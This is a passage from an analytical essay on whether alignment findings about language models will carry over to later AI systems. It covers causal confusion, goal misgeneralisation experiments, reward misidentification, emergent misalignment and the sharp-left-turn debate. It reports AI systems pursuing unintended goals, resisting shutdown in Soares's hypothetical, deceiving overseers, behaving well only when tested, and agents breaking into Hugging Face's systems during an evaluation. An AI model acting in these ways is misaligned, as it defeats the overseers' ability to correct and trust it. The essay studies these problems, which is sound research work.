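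Invariance methods change the objective as well as the data. Developers label each training example with its environment, or "domain", and train the model to rely on patterns that hold in every domain. If shorts predict ice cream well in a sunny city and badly in a cloudy one, the method should discard shorts as a predictor. Kirk and Krueger point out that the labels may be hard to get and that it is unclear whether the methods work in practice. They add that even in principle, the methods probably can't deal with causal confusion in general.

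The solution could change more than a model's bad habits. Language models predict text partly by inferring what sort of person wrote it and where, and the patterns they use to do this naturally differ between sources. A method that penalised those patterns too broadly could alter how a model takes on a character or responds to context, and much of what researchers know about steering language models concerns these behaviours. Studies of which shortcuts reward models take would also need repeating.

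Online training would remove the separation between training and use. Kirk and Krueger think this looks dangerous, because the model's own actions could change its situation so fast that a catastrophe happens before any update can help. Online training might also require models that learn from far fewer examples.

Evaluations would lose the most value here, because a test measures a system as it was on the day of the test. Steven Byrnes (2025) makes this point in *Foom & Doom 2* about the continually learning systems he expects. He writes that even a system with good intentions at one moment "becomes a different AGI as you run it". Redwood Research has described a related danger, "whac-a-mole misalignment", in which alignment wears away over many modifications even though the developers select for it each time, using fixed and unreliable metrics. The scenario begins with a system that has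 long-term memory so that it can learn about new research topics for months. Redwood doesn't claim that alignment always wears away like this.

Online training could also make some existing worries less relevant. Byrnes thinks that people who study language models overrate goal misgeneralisation because they picture a system that trains first and acts afterwards. If the system keeps learning, its actions immediately become training data, and a bad result corrects its estimate of what is worth doing. He makes an exception for irreversible actions, such as editing its own reward function, where the correction comes too late. He makes another for things the system deliberately avoids trying, as people avoid addictive drugs.

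Online fine-tuning, for example with human preferences, is the least disruptive of the solutions that involve interaction, because developers keep the pretrained model. Kirk and Krueger doubted whether fine-tuning can correct that model's representations at all, and wondered whether people could realistically supply enough feedback. Since language models already went through RLHF in 2022, a solution based on online fine-tuning might seem to satisfy the transfer condition automatically.

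Whether the solution would outdate alignment research on language models depends on how much fine-tuning it takes. *Foom & Doom 2* gives a "somewhat-made-up" example in which the chance that a model outputs a correct proof of a difficult theorem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and the later stages multiply it by 300, by choosing among behaviours that the model picked up from people. Byrnes thinks this is why today's models are mostly nice. He warns that this could change if developers scale up the last stage, since training that rewards success by any means also rewards lying and cheating when they succeed. A solution that relies on a lot of this training could therefore undermine alignment findings, even if a small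 amount would not.

The most speculative solution would use language to extract the causal knowledge that Evans expected models to gain from text. With the right prompt, a pretrained model might produce causally correct statements. Developers could fine-tune the model on those statements or connect it to a separate component that does the causal inference. Fine-tuning would change little besides the data. It might even make some alignment research more useful, because people can monitor reasoning that passes through written language.

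A hybrid would be harder to assess, because findings about the language model would describe only one part of the system. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* argues that a system can be misaligned even if each part is aligned, and cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. The attackers split their operation into small tasks that seemed innocent, and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude carried out the tasks without seeing what they were for. The essay also suggests that this problem may be limited, because some component may need to see the whole plan to coordinate it, and an aligned model in that position would have some idea of what it was doing.

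### A sudden gain in competence

Kirk and Krueger also warn that if a model suddenly loses its causal confusion during fine-tuning, it is likely to show "a sudden leap in competence and generality", because it can now perform in a much wider range of situations. The reasoning is that one causal error can impair many abilities. A system that treats shorts as a cause of ice-cream purchases will fail at selling ice cream, forecasting demand and deciding where to open a shop, and correcting that error will improve all three at once.

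They raise this mainly as a point about forecasting, but it also affects whether findings transfer to later systems. If competence rises slowly, researchers can check at each step whether their findings still hold. If it jumps, they would have findings about a confused system and already be facing a much more capable one, with no intermediate systems to test. At the same time, they would lose any assurance that depended on the old system being unable to do something.

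Nobody had shown such a jump when they wrote, and they acknowledged that fine-tuning might not cure causal confusion at all. A jump is likely only if the confusion has a few common causes. If a model has thousands of unrelated confusions, fine-tuning will probably remove them a few at a time, and competence will rise gradually. Kirk's remark that models can be more or less confused fits a gradual rise at least as well as a jump.

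### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how beliefs about the solution affect the value of research on language models. Mainstream machine learning might solve the problem in three ways, each of which would leave a different share of today's alignment research usable.

| Route | Share that carries over | Probability, case A | Probability, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
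| Scale alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Online fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| New architecture | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Expected share** | | **0.61** | **0.39** |

In case A, the expected share of the research that survives is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61. Someone convinced by Kirk and Krueger's thesis might move to case B, where the same calculation gives 0.39. That is a considerable loss, but nearly two-fifths of the research is still expected to survive.

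The result is sensitive to how much research carries over to a new architecture. If that share is 0.5 instead of 0.2, case A gives 0.67 and case B gives 0.57, so the two cases are close. Disagreement about the probability of a new architecture therefore matters less if most research would carry over.

The calculation also treats every route as equally dangerous. If research matters three times as much on the new-architecture route because its systems are more dangerous, the weighted expected share falls to 0.49 in case A and 0.29 in case B.

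*When capabilities work is the safe bet* uses a similar calculation to reach an unusual recommendation, which is to make language models more capable. It starts from the probability that the first superintelligence will be based on a language model and the belief that language models are unusually easy to align. It then imagines a "super genius" whose effort can shift any one factor by 10%. In the example, safety research on language models lowers the chance of doom by 1%, while capabilities work on them lowers it by almost 3% more, because it makes language models likelier to reach superintelligence first. Kirk and Krueger treat the route to a solution as something mainstream researchers will decide, whereas *When capabilities work is the safe bet* treats it as something a safety-minded person might try to influence.

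### Byrnes and his critics

All five solutions on Kirk and Krueger's list could keep much of the language model, but Byrnes expects a much bigger change. He thinks that language models will never become AGI, and that "brain-like" AI will, by using the learning algorithms that let people invent science and run companies. *Foom & Doom 1* offers the human cortex as evidence that such algorithms exist, because it does all this with one more or less uniform design that nobody yet understands. Byrnes puts brain-like AGI in the same broad family as MuZero, a game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning, and thinks it will have more in common with MuZero than with language models in ways that matter for safety.

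Byrnes's main reason is that language models get their behaviour directly from human examples. When a model is pretrained on text where a person writes a certain word in a certain context, it becomes more likely to write that word there. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". People often write kindly, so the model does too, without needing an ulterior motive. A brain-like system, by contrast, would learn only facts from watching people. In Byrnes's example, an observer with no social drives sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream. It learns that queueing gets you ice cream, and will queue if it already wants some, but it has no desire to copy Ahmed. Such a system's desires would come from its reward function, the code that scores what it does. According to Byrnes, nobody knows what to write in that code to stop the system from trying to kill everyone.

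On this view, Claude's niceness is evidence about Claude but not about a successor that learns in another way. Liron Shapira, introducing a 2026 interview with Byrnes of the Astera Institute, reported that Byrnes still expected a shift to "ruthless sociopath AI".

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied under *Foom & Doom 2*. He agreed that MuZero and language models can differ a great deal from an alignment perspective, but he expects many or most of the techniques he thinks about to work on both, including RLHF, interpretability and control (measures to keep an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned). He also thinks that if a MuZero-like approach takes over, it will probably do so gradually, with language models as components. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* similarly suggested that although human brains use less imitation than language models, engineers could modify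 a brain-like algorithm and give it an enormous amount of imitation training on the best data. The commenter thought this would probably make it work better.

Byrnes and Greenblatt differ most sharply over RLHF. Byrnes considers the obvious proposal of training a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and using its output as the brain-like system's reward. He thinks this would fail because RLHF works only when optimisation is weak. Engineers penalise a language model for straying far from its pretrained behaviour, and without that penalty it ends up printing nonsense such as "bean bean bean". A brain-like system starts with no behaviour worth staying close to, so weak optimisation would teach it nothing. Under strong optimisation, a competent agent would find and exploit the classifier's mistakes. The classifier also can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught",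 and Byrnes expects the system to learn the latter.

This is a good argument that RLHF as a procedure could carry over without its effect, and Greenblatt's short reply doesn't answer it. It is much weaker against interpretability, because people might still be able to look for a system's motives even if those motives came from a different source. Byrnes's pessimism about control rests on a separate claim, that the transition will be too fast for it. The argument also depends on a brain-like system containing no imitation of people. Byrnes expects imitation to add nothing that language models don't already do better. But if it improved performance even slightly, companies would have good reason to include it, and a successor would then inherit something from human text.

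*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, arranges the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017 and RLHF in 2022. It gauges the size of the break by which of these ancestors AGI and language models will share. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning. If it does, alignment findings that depend only on deep learning have a fair chance of applying to it, but findings that depend on transformers or chatbots don't.

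The essay estimates when the next paradigm will arrive using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers are nine years old, which suggests nine more years until an equally important advance, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the estimate is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within five. These estimates are crude because each relies on a single date, but if they are even roughly right, a new paradigm could arrive while today's alignment researchers are in mid-career, and they would have to find out quickly which of their results still held. Byrnes expects them to have even less time, with at most two years between a brain-like approach seeming irrelevant and its reaching superintelligence, and concludes that people must do the alignment work beforehand.

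Some people conclude from this that it would be better for language models to reach AGI before another paradigm does. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* calls the paradigm lucky because language models can talk, and have absorbed human knowledge and values, long before they are capable enough to take over. Byrnes gives three replies in *Foom & Doom 2*. He doesn't think language models can reach AGI. If they did, he would expect them to invent the more dangerous paradigm themselves. And getting them there would probably take much more reinforcement learning and open-ended learning, which would remove the features that make them safe today. This last reply applies the transfer condition within the language-model paradigm, since a system can keep the same name and architecture but lose the properties that alignment findings depended on.

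### Reasons to study language models anyway

Even someone who expects a big break has reasons to keep working on language models. Methods may carry over even if particular findings don't. A good deal of alignment research assumes only that a system learns from data, and some control research assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer. Researchers who have learned to design a convincing test for deception can design another, and an organisation with staff, computing power and access to companies' models doesn't have to start again when the architecture changes. The 0.2 in the illustrative calculation may therefore be too low if it is meant to cover skills and institutions as well as published results. Kirk and Krueger's reply is about the research itself and doesn't deny any of this.

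Language models may also help to build, test and supervise their successors. In that case aligning them is worthwhile even if no finding about them applies to those successors. An assistant that sabotages safety work, or confidently reports success when it has failed, would be harmful during the transition. Byrnes is sceptical about how far such help can go. He imagines a strong AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A weaker AI can't spot-check one of its decisions, because each decision builds on learning that the weaker AI lacks, so checking even a small sample would mean redoing most of the project. This counts against supervising a continually learning system by sampling its output, but a trustworthy assistant would still have plenty of other uses, such as running experiments on the successor before anyone deploys it.

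Finally, every research programme assumes something about what kind of system will be built. Byrnes's work assumes brain-like AGI, and if language models reach AGI first, much of his work on reward functions may go unused. Purely conceptual work applies to a wider range of systems, but its premises still have to fit the one that people eventually build. The transfer condition is therefore not enough by itself to justify abandoning research on language models, since any alternative has its own transfer condition, usually with less evidence about whether it will hold. The condition is more useful for choosing projects within language model research. For example, a study of why reward training produces deception is likely to stay useful longer than a study of how one chatbot phrases its refusals.

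## The view that misdirected goals will survive gains in competence

People who hold this view expect mainstream machine learning to correct many of a system's mistaken beliefs about the world but leave wrong goals in place. A mistaken belief usually makes a system fail at what it is trying to do, so its developers, or the system itself, will notice and correct it. A wrong goal doesn't make the system fail by its own standards, so the system has no reason of its own to change that goal.

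If the ice-cream seller gives away shorts because it believes that shorts increase ice-cream sales, it will realize its mistake when sales don't rise, provided it is at all competent. But if its goal is to get people into shorts, it can learn that sunshine drives ice-cream sales without changing that goal. It may even use what it has learned about the weather to choose the days when people will accept shorts most readily.

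### Why failure corrects beliefs but not goals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the best-known version of the argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some AI system will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the system's alignment to fail to generalise at the same time. He doesn't assume that the system rewrites itself, since humans are more capable than other animals without being able to do that.

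Soares explains the difference by comparing competence to a well that systems slide into. Systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan usefully from many different training tasks, because the same simple logic underlies them all. A system can therefore become competent from many starting points. But a competent system's goal is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls it towards what the developers want.

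Competence also undermines some kinds of safety training. Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and teaches them to let designated operators remove them from a game. The systems also answer moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the systems' training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. But their training to accept shutdown fails, because a system that plans well can see that staying on is useful for almost any goal.

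His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it did so through hunger and sexual desire, since those ancestors couldn't reason about genetic fitness. People can reason about it now, but they still use condoms. Clever people often want more accurate beliefs, but they don't want to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with a calculation about reproduction.

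This is a single case, and Soares acknowledges that AI developers can foresee difficulties that natural selection couldn't. Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to turn into a motive. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want before anyone begins to shape its behavior, so later training at least has a suitable concept to work with.

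More recent arguments on AI safety forums focus on feedback. Almost any training task rewards general competence, even a badly designed one. A model that learns to cheat on a flawed maths test may still become more capable. Training rewards good goals only where people have judged conduct correctly, and if the judges like flattery, the model may learn to flatter. When a capable system makes a mistake in a calculation after training, its program crashes or its bridge design fails a simulation, and it can look for the error. It has no similar outside check on its values, because it judges them by those same values.

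An important exception is a system whose goal is to do what its developers want. Any misunderstanding of their wishes is then a mistaken belief, which the system has reason to correct. Christiano's assistant, which buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, is an example. The dispute is therefore partly about how accurately training has to instil that one goal. A system that has it roughly right might correct the remaining errors itself. But a system that has learned to *appear* to do what its developers want would have no such reason to correct itself, and greater competence would make it better at deceiving them.

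On this view, mainstream machine learning could fix a system's causal confusion about the world and make the system more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions would probably make the system more competent in new situations. But if the scores are systematically biased, better predictions could also make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

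### The coin and the wall

The standard experiment uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. An agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Krueger and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

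This is causal confusion about a goal. The coin caused the reward, but in training the agent always reached the coin and the end of the level together. Aiming for either would have earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the training data which one mattered.

Langosco and colleagues then investigated what the agent had learned. The agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate fell once the agent had passed the wall. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, the actor had learned to go right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

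Similar behaviour appeared in a maze game. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys kept collecting every key when the ratio was reversed, though half of the keys were now useless. The keys had helped to cause the reward, so these agents had mistaken a means of getting the reward for the goal itself.

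In a fourth test, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials), but neither choice was obviously right, because its designers could have meant either the colour or the shape. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives a robotics example with the same ambiguity, in which a robot learns to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase there. Its training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so no amount of intelligence would let the robot work out which is correct from those data alone.

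Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. For a recorded path τ through the environment, one calculates how likely the path would be if it came from an agent seeking some reward R, averaged over the possible rewards:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each reward, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding average over policies not optimised for anything. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

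Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. This supports the optimists' view, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. In the maze, agents still relied on location when the cheese moved around within a small region of the top right corner, and stopped doing so only when the region was quite large.

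Without that knowledge, it can be hard even to notice the failure. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the standard agent's result would look like partial success. The researchers thought the difference between the two agents could have come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any reward information, did turn back for the coin.

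Plaut and his collaborators tried letting the agent ask a mentor to take over when it was uncertain. Several established methods for detecting OOD situations did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level lasted. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. He calls all the methods moderately successful at best.

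### Five more cases

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues looked for the same failure in a wider range of systems. In each case, something stayed constant or nearly constant during training, so the wrong goal could earn as much reward as the right one.

| Case | Intended goal | Goal that the behaviour served | What stayed constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster game | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Monsters were nearly always present |
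| Tree game | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | The agent was too unskilled to run out of trees |
| Arithmetic | Calculate, with few questions to the user | Ask a question, then calculate | Every example had two unknown quantities |
| Following a partner | Visit the places that give reward | Imitate the partner | The partner always went the right way |
| InstructGPT | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when harmful | Possibly, few questions were harmful |

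In the partner case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a bot that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with one that always went the wrong way. The agent followed it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own penalties and so had the information to notice the mistake. This resembles what Soares predicts, although an agent that had never had a misleading partner had little opportunity to learn what a run of penalties meant. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was incompetent but less harmful. Unlike most of the other cases, this one arose in a system that the researchers had not designed to fail.

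The arithmetic case involved a language model and no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before giving an answer. When they then told it to add 6 and 2, it asked what 6 was.

The tree game tests Byrnes's suggestion that a system will correct its own goals if it keeps learning. The agent never stopped learning, and trees grew back faster when more were left. As the agent became skilled at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover. Continual learning corrected the goal only when the damage was reversible, and Byrnes allows irreversible damage as one of the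 exceptions to his suggestion.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but give little evidence of how often it will. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of the cases to show it. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that gave advice on shoplifting, may not be an example. OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the model may have been doing what the ratings rewarded.

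### When the reward is confused

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. In RLHF, the reward model itself can be causally confused before the agent has learned anything, as in the still water example.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in three simulated robot tasks. They took 52,326 pairs of robot movements, used a known "true" reward to decide which movement in each pair was better, and trained a reward model to give that movement the higher total reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

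| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon usually approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative and keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth. It therefore gave a higher score for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient. The robot trained on this reward also earned more of it on average than the robot that fed the patient properly, so poor optimisation wasn't to blame, and a more capable robot would have earned even more of the wrong reward.

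Testing on held-out comparisons couldn't reveal the problem, just as testing on held-out recordings couldn't for the driving imitators. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, but here too the designer had to know which ones to remove.

Chen and colleagues tried to choose more informative comparisons by ranking whole sequences of behaviour and selecting the ones that most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. In a grid where the agent had to cross a row of lava, this method raised the average return from 8.70 to 17.65. The results depended mostly on how many of five training runs ended with a reward model that had learned the spurious goal. No method did well on a task that required finding the right door, and the researchers described their statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

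### Hidden incentives

Krueger had already studied a related way for good performance to conceal a problem. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The developers want only better predictions, but the score rewards both. The incentive to change users is "hidden" when the learning algorithm does not respond to it, and changing the algorithm can reveal it.

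Their clearest experiment is a repeated game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to increase its reward by changing its own future situation, which the researchers wanted to prevent.

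Agents with ordinary training defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards hadn't changed. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the reward for each action from experience, also ended up cooperating persistently in three of five runs, because of a spurious correlation. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated in one round, it had probably cooperated in the round before. The earlier move earned the extra reward, but the algorithm gave some of the credit to the current one.

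The researchers could mostly prevent this by moving agents between copies of the game, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier moves. The same remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made that recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

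Small game-playing agents know almost nothing about people, so findings about them may not apply to language models. The most surprising evidence on this question comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The team includes Owain Evans, who had argued under the 2022 post that language models could learn about causes from text. The researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, and some claimed that humans should be enslaved. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

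*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the original experiments, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, so the insecure code alone can't explain it. A plausible explanation is that the training examples were consistent with both a narrow lesson (write flawed code) and a broad one (act with bad intentions), and the models learned something closer to the broad one. The same kind of ambiguity led the CoinRun agents to run past the coin.

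Other researchers have found the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Misalignment can also spread through data that look harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. It then removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, even though no one reading the numbers could have identified which pattern to remove.

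Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but none taught the narrow task equally well with less misalignment.

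Anthropic's November 2025 finding about reward hacking suggests a similar connection between narrow cheating and wider misconduct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have been driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal the answers. Any account of the agents' motives is an inference from what they wrote and did. But they were plainly competent, and a better understanding of cause and effect would not obviously have stopped them. It is less clear whether the incident was a case of goal misgeneralisation, which would require that their training rewarded only what OpenAI intended.

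### The case that good goals generalise well

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues, against Soares, that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. A person can tell that a famine is bad without knowing how to end one, and can form sensible opinions about situations that no human has the power to create. People also write constantly about what they value, so a language model can learn human values from its training text, whereas acting effectively in the world over long periods is much harder to learn. If he is right, a system should have a well-developed model of what people want before it is capable enough to do great harm.

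Some of the evidence for emergent misalignment supports Millidge. The models responded differently to the same kind of insecure code depending on why the user wanted it, so they were sensitive to intentions. They may also retain their understanding after training has corrupted their behavior. In the experiment with financial data, the researchers took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original Llama model and added it to the misaligned one. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, above the original model's 56.3%. The rate of misaligned answers fell by about half, to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

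This would not reassure Soares, who never doubted that a capable system would understand what people want. He wrote in 2022 that language models' good answers to moral questions were weak evidence about alignment in either direction. The financial experiment also fits his view, since the model behaved dishonestly even though it evidently had a usable representation of honesty. Millidge's argument also requires that training can easily connect a model's behavior to its understanding of human values. Emergent misalignment suggests that a fairly small amount of training can change that connection a great deal, for better or worse.

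In broader alignment training, developers would train a model directly on the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control, in many different settings, instead of hoping that good behaviour in chat will carry over. The CoinRun result gives some reason for optimism, because a few varied examples had a large effect. But Shah and colleagues warn that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety, since countless things stay constant throughout training, including the absence of a major world war. A language model may also recognise unusual high-stakes scenarios as tests and learn to behave well only in tests.

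### Results that would separate the two views

Both sides expect better scores on questions about ethics, so those scores won't settle the dispute. It would be more useful to train increasingly capable models on the same data, in which the intended goal and a substitute always go together, and then test them on cases where the two differ. If Millidge is right, more capable models should choose the intended goal more often. Shah and colleagues asked for studies of how goal misgeneralisation changes with scale, and of what fraction of the features that stay constant in training cause it when they later vary.

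Another experiment would repeat the partner test with a system that can understand an explanation. Researchers would tell the system, without training it further, that it is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. If it changes course, its error was at least partly a mistaken belief. If it can describe the intended goal accurately but carries on as before, its goal is wrong. The system must not think that anyone is watching, because a system with a wrong goal would also have a reason to comply under observation. For this reason, Plaut considers the change from supervised to unsupervised conditions a critical distribution shift. Experimenters can't easily reproduce that change.

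It would also help to know whether good behavior spreads as readily as bad. If training a model to be scrupulous about code made it equally scrupulous about money and medicine, emergent misalignment would look like one result of a general tendency for models to behave consistently across subjects, and developers could use that tendency. If only bad behavior spread that easily, Soares's pessimism would be easier to justify.

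None of these experiments would necessarily change Soares's mind, because he expects alignment to look good until the sharp left turn. He said he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without such a turn. He could not specify the thresholds in advance but hoped to recognise them when he saw them. He also conceded that most of the early evidence he expected was already available in 2022, so people who doubted him then would probably keep doubting him until it was too late, a feature of his view he called inconvenient.

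## What a model can learn about causes from fixed data

The argument about wrong goals assumes that a capable system will have accurate beliefs about what causes what. Kirk and Krueger doubted this for systems trained on a fixed dataset. Unlike most of the dispute, this part allows proof, and their argument needs only arithmetic, applied to an example about shorts and ice cream.

### One number for two climates

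Write X for wearing shorts, Y for buying ice cream and Z for sunshine, each equal to 1 when true and 0 when false. The model sees X and Y but never Z. Kirk and Krueger suppose that people in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of dull ones:

P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=1) = 0.9
P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=0) = 0.25

To finish the calculation, one also needs to know how people dress. Assume that everywhere they wear shorts on 90% of sunny days and 10% of dull ones. In a town where half of all days are sunny, 45 days in every 100 are then sunny days with shorts, and 5 are dull days with shorts. Nine-tenths of the shorts days are sunny, so

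P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.835.

In a town where only a tenth of days are sunny, 9 days in 100 are sunny with shorts and 9 are dull with shorts. A day with shorts is therefore equally likely to be sunny or dull, and the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575.

Suppose an engineer pools equal numbers of days from the two towns and trains a model by ERM. The best single estimate is 0.766, which is closer to the sunny town's figure because 50 of every 68 shorts days come from there. It is too low by 0.069 in the sunny town and too high by 0.191 in the dull one. Ten million more days in the same proportions will only make this estimate more precise. Adding days from the town where the model will be used doesn't solve the problem either, unless they outnumber the other town's days so heavily that those no longer affect the estimate.

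Kirk and Krueger's own version contains a slip. They weight the two probabilities by P(Z), how often the sun shines, when the observed frequency depends on P(Z | X), how often it shines on days when people wear shorts. Their weighting gives 0.575 in the sunny town and 0.315 in the dull one. These numbers do mean something, but they answer a different question, which is how often people would buy ice cream if somebody made everyone wear shorts whatever the weather. Statisticians write this as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) and call the weighting the adjustment formula. (It is a coincidence of the chosen figures that 0.575 turns up twice.)

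Kirk and Krueger's conclusion still holds after the correction, because both weightings change with the climate. If anything, the correct condition is slightly stricter than the one they wrote. The new place must be as sunny as the average training place, as they said, but people there must also dress the same way. In a town that is sunny half the time but where people wear shorts on half the dull days, the figure drops from 0.835 to 0.668.

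So far the model has only had to predict. Suppose that sunshine alone drives ice-cream purchases, so that people buy at a rate of 0.9 in sunshine and 0.25 without it, whether or not they are in shorts.

| | Sunny half the time | Sunny a tenth of the time | Pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases among people in shorts | 0.835 | 0.575 | 0.766 |
| Purchases among people not in shorts | 0.315 | 0.258 | 0.280 |
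| Purchases if everyone had to wear shorts | 0.575 | 0.315 | 0.445 |
| Purchases if nobody could wear shorts | 0.575 | 0.315 | 0.445 |

In the sunny town, people in shorts buy ice cream with probability 0.835, compared with 0.315 for other people. But wearing shorts doesn't affect whether someone buys ice cream, so handing out shorts would not increase sales.

If each example were labelled with its town, the model could learn 0.835 for one town and 0.575 for the other, which would correct its predictions. It would still be wrong about causes, because the misleading gap also appears within each town's data. Kirk and Krueger treat labelling the data and observing Z as the same remedy, but a label identifies only the town, not the weather on the day.

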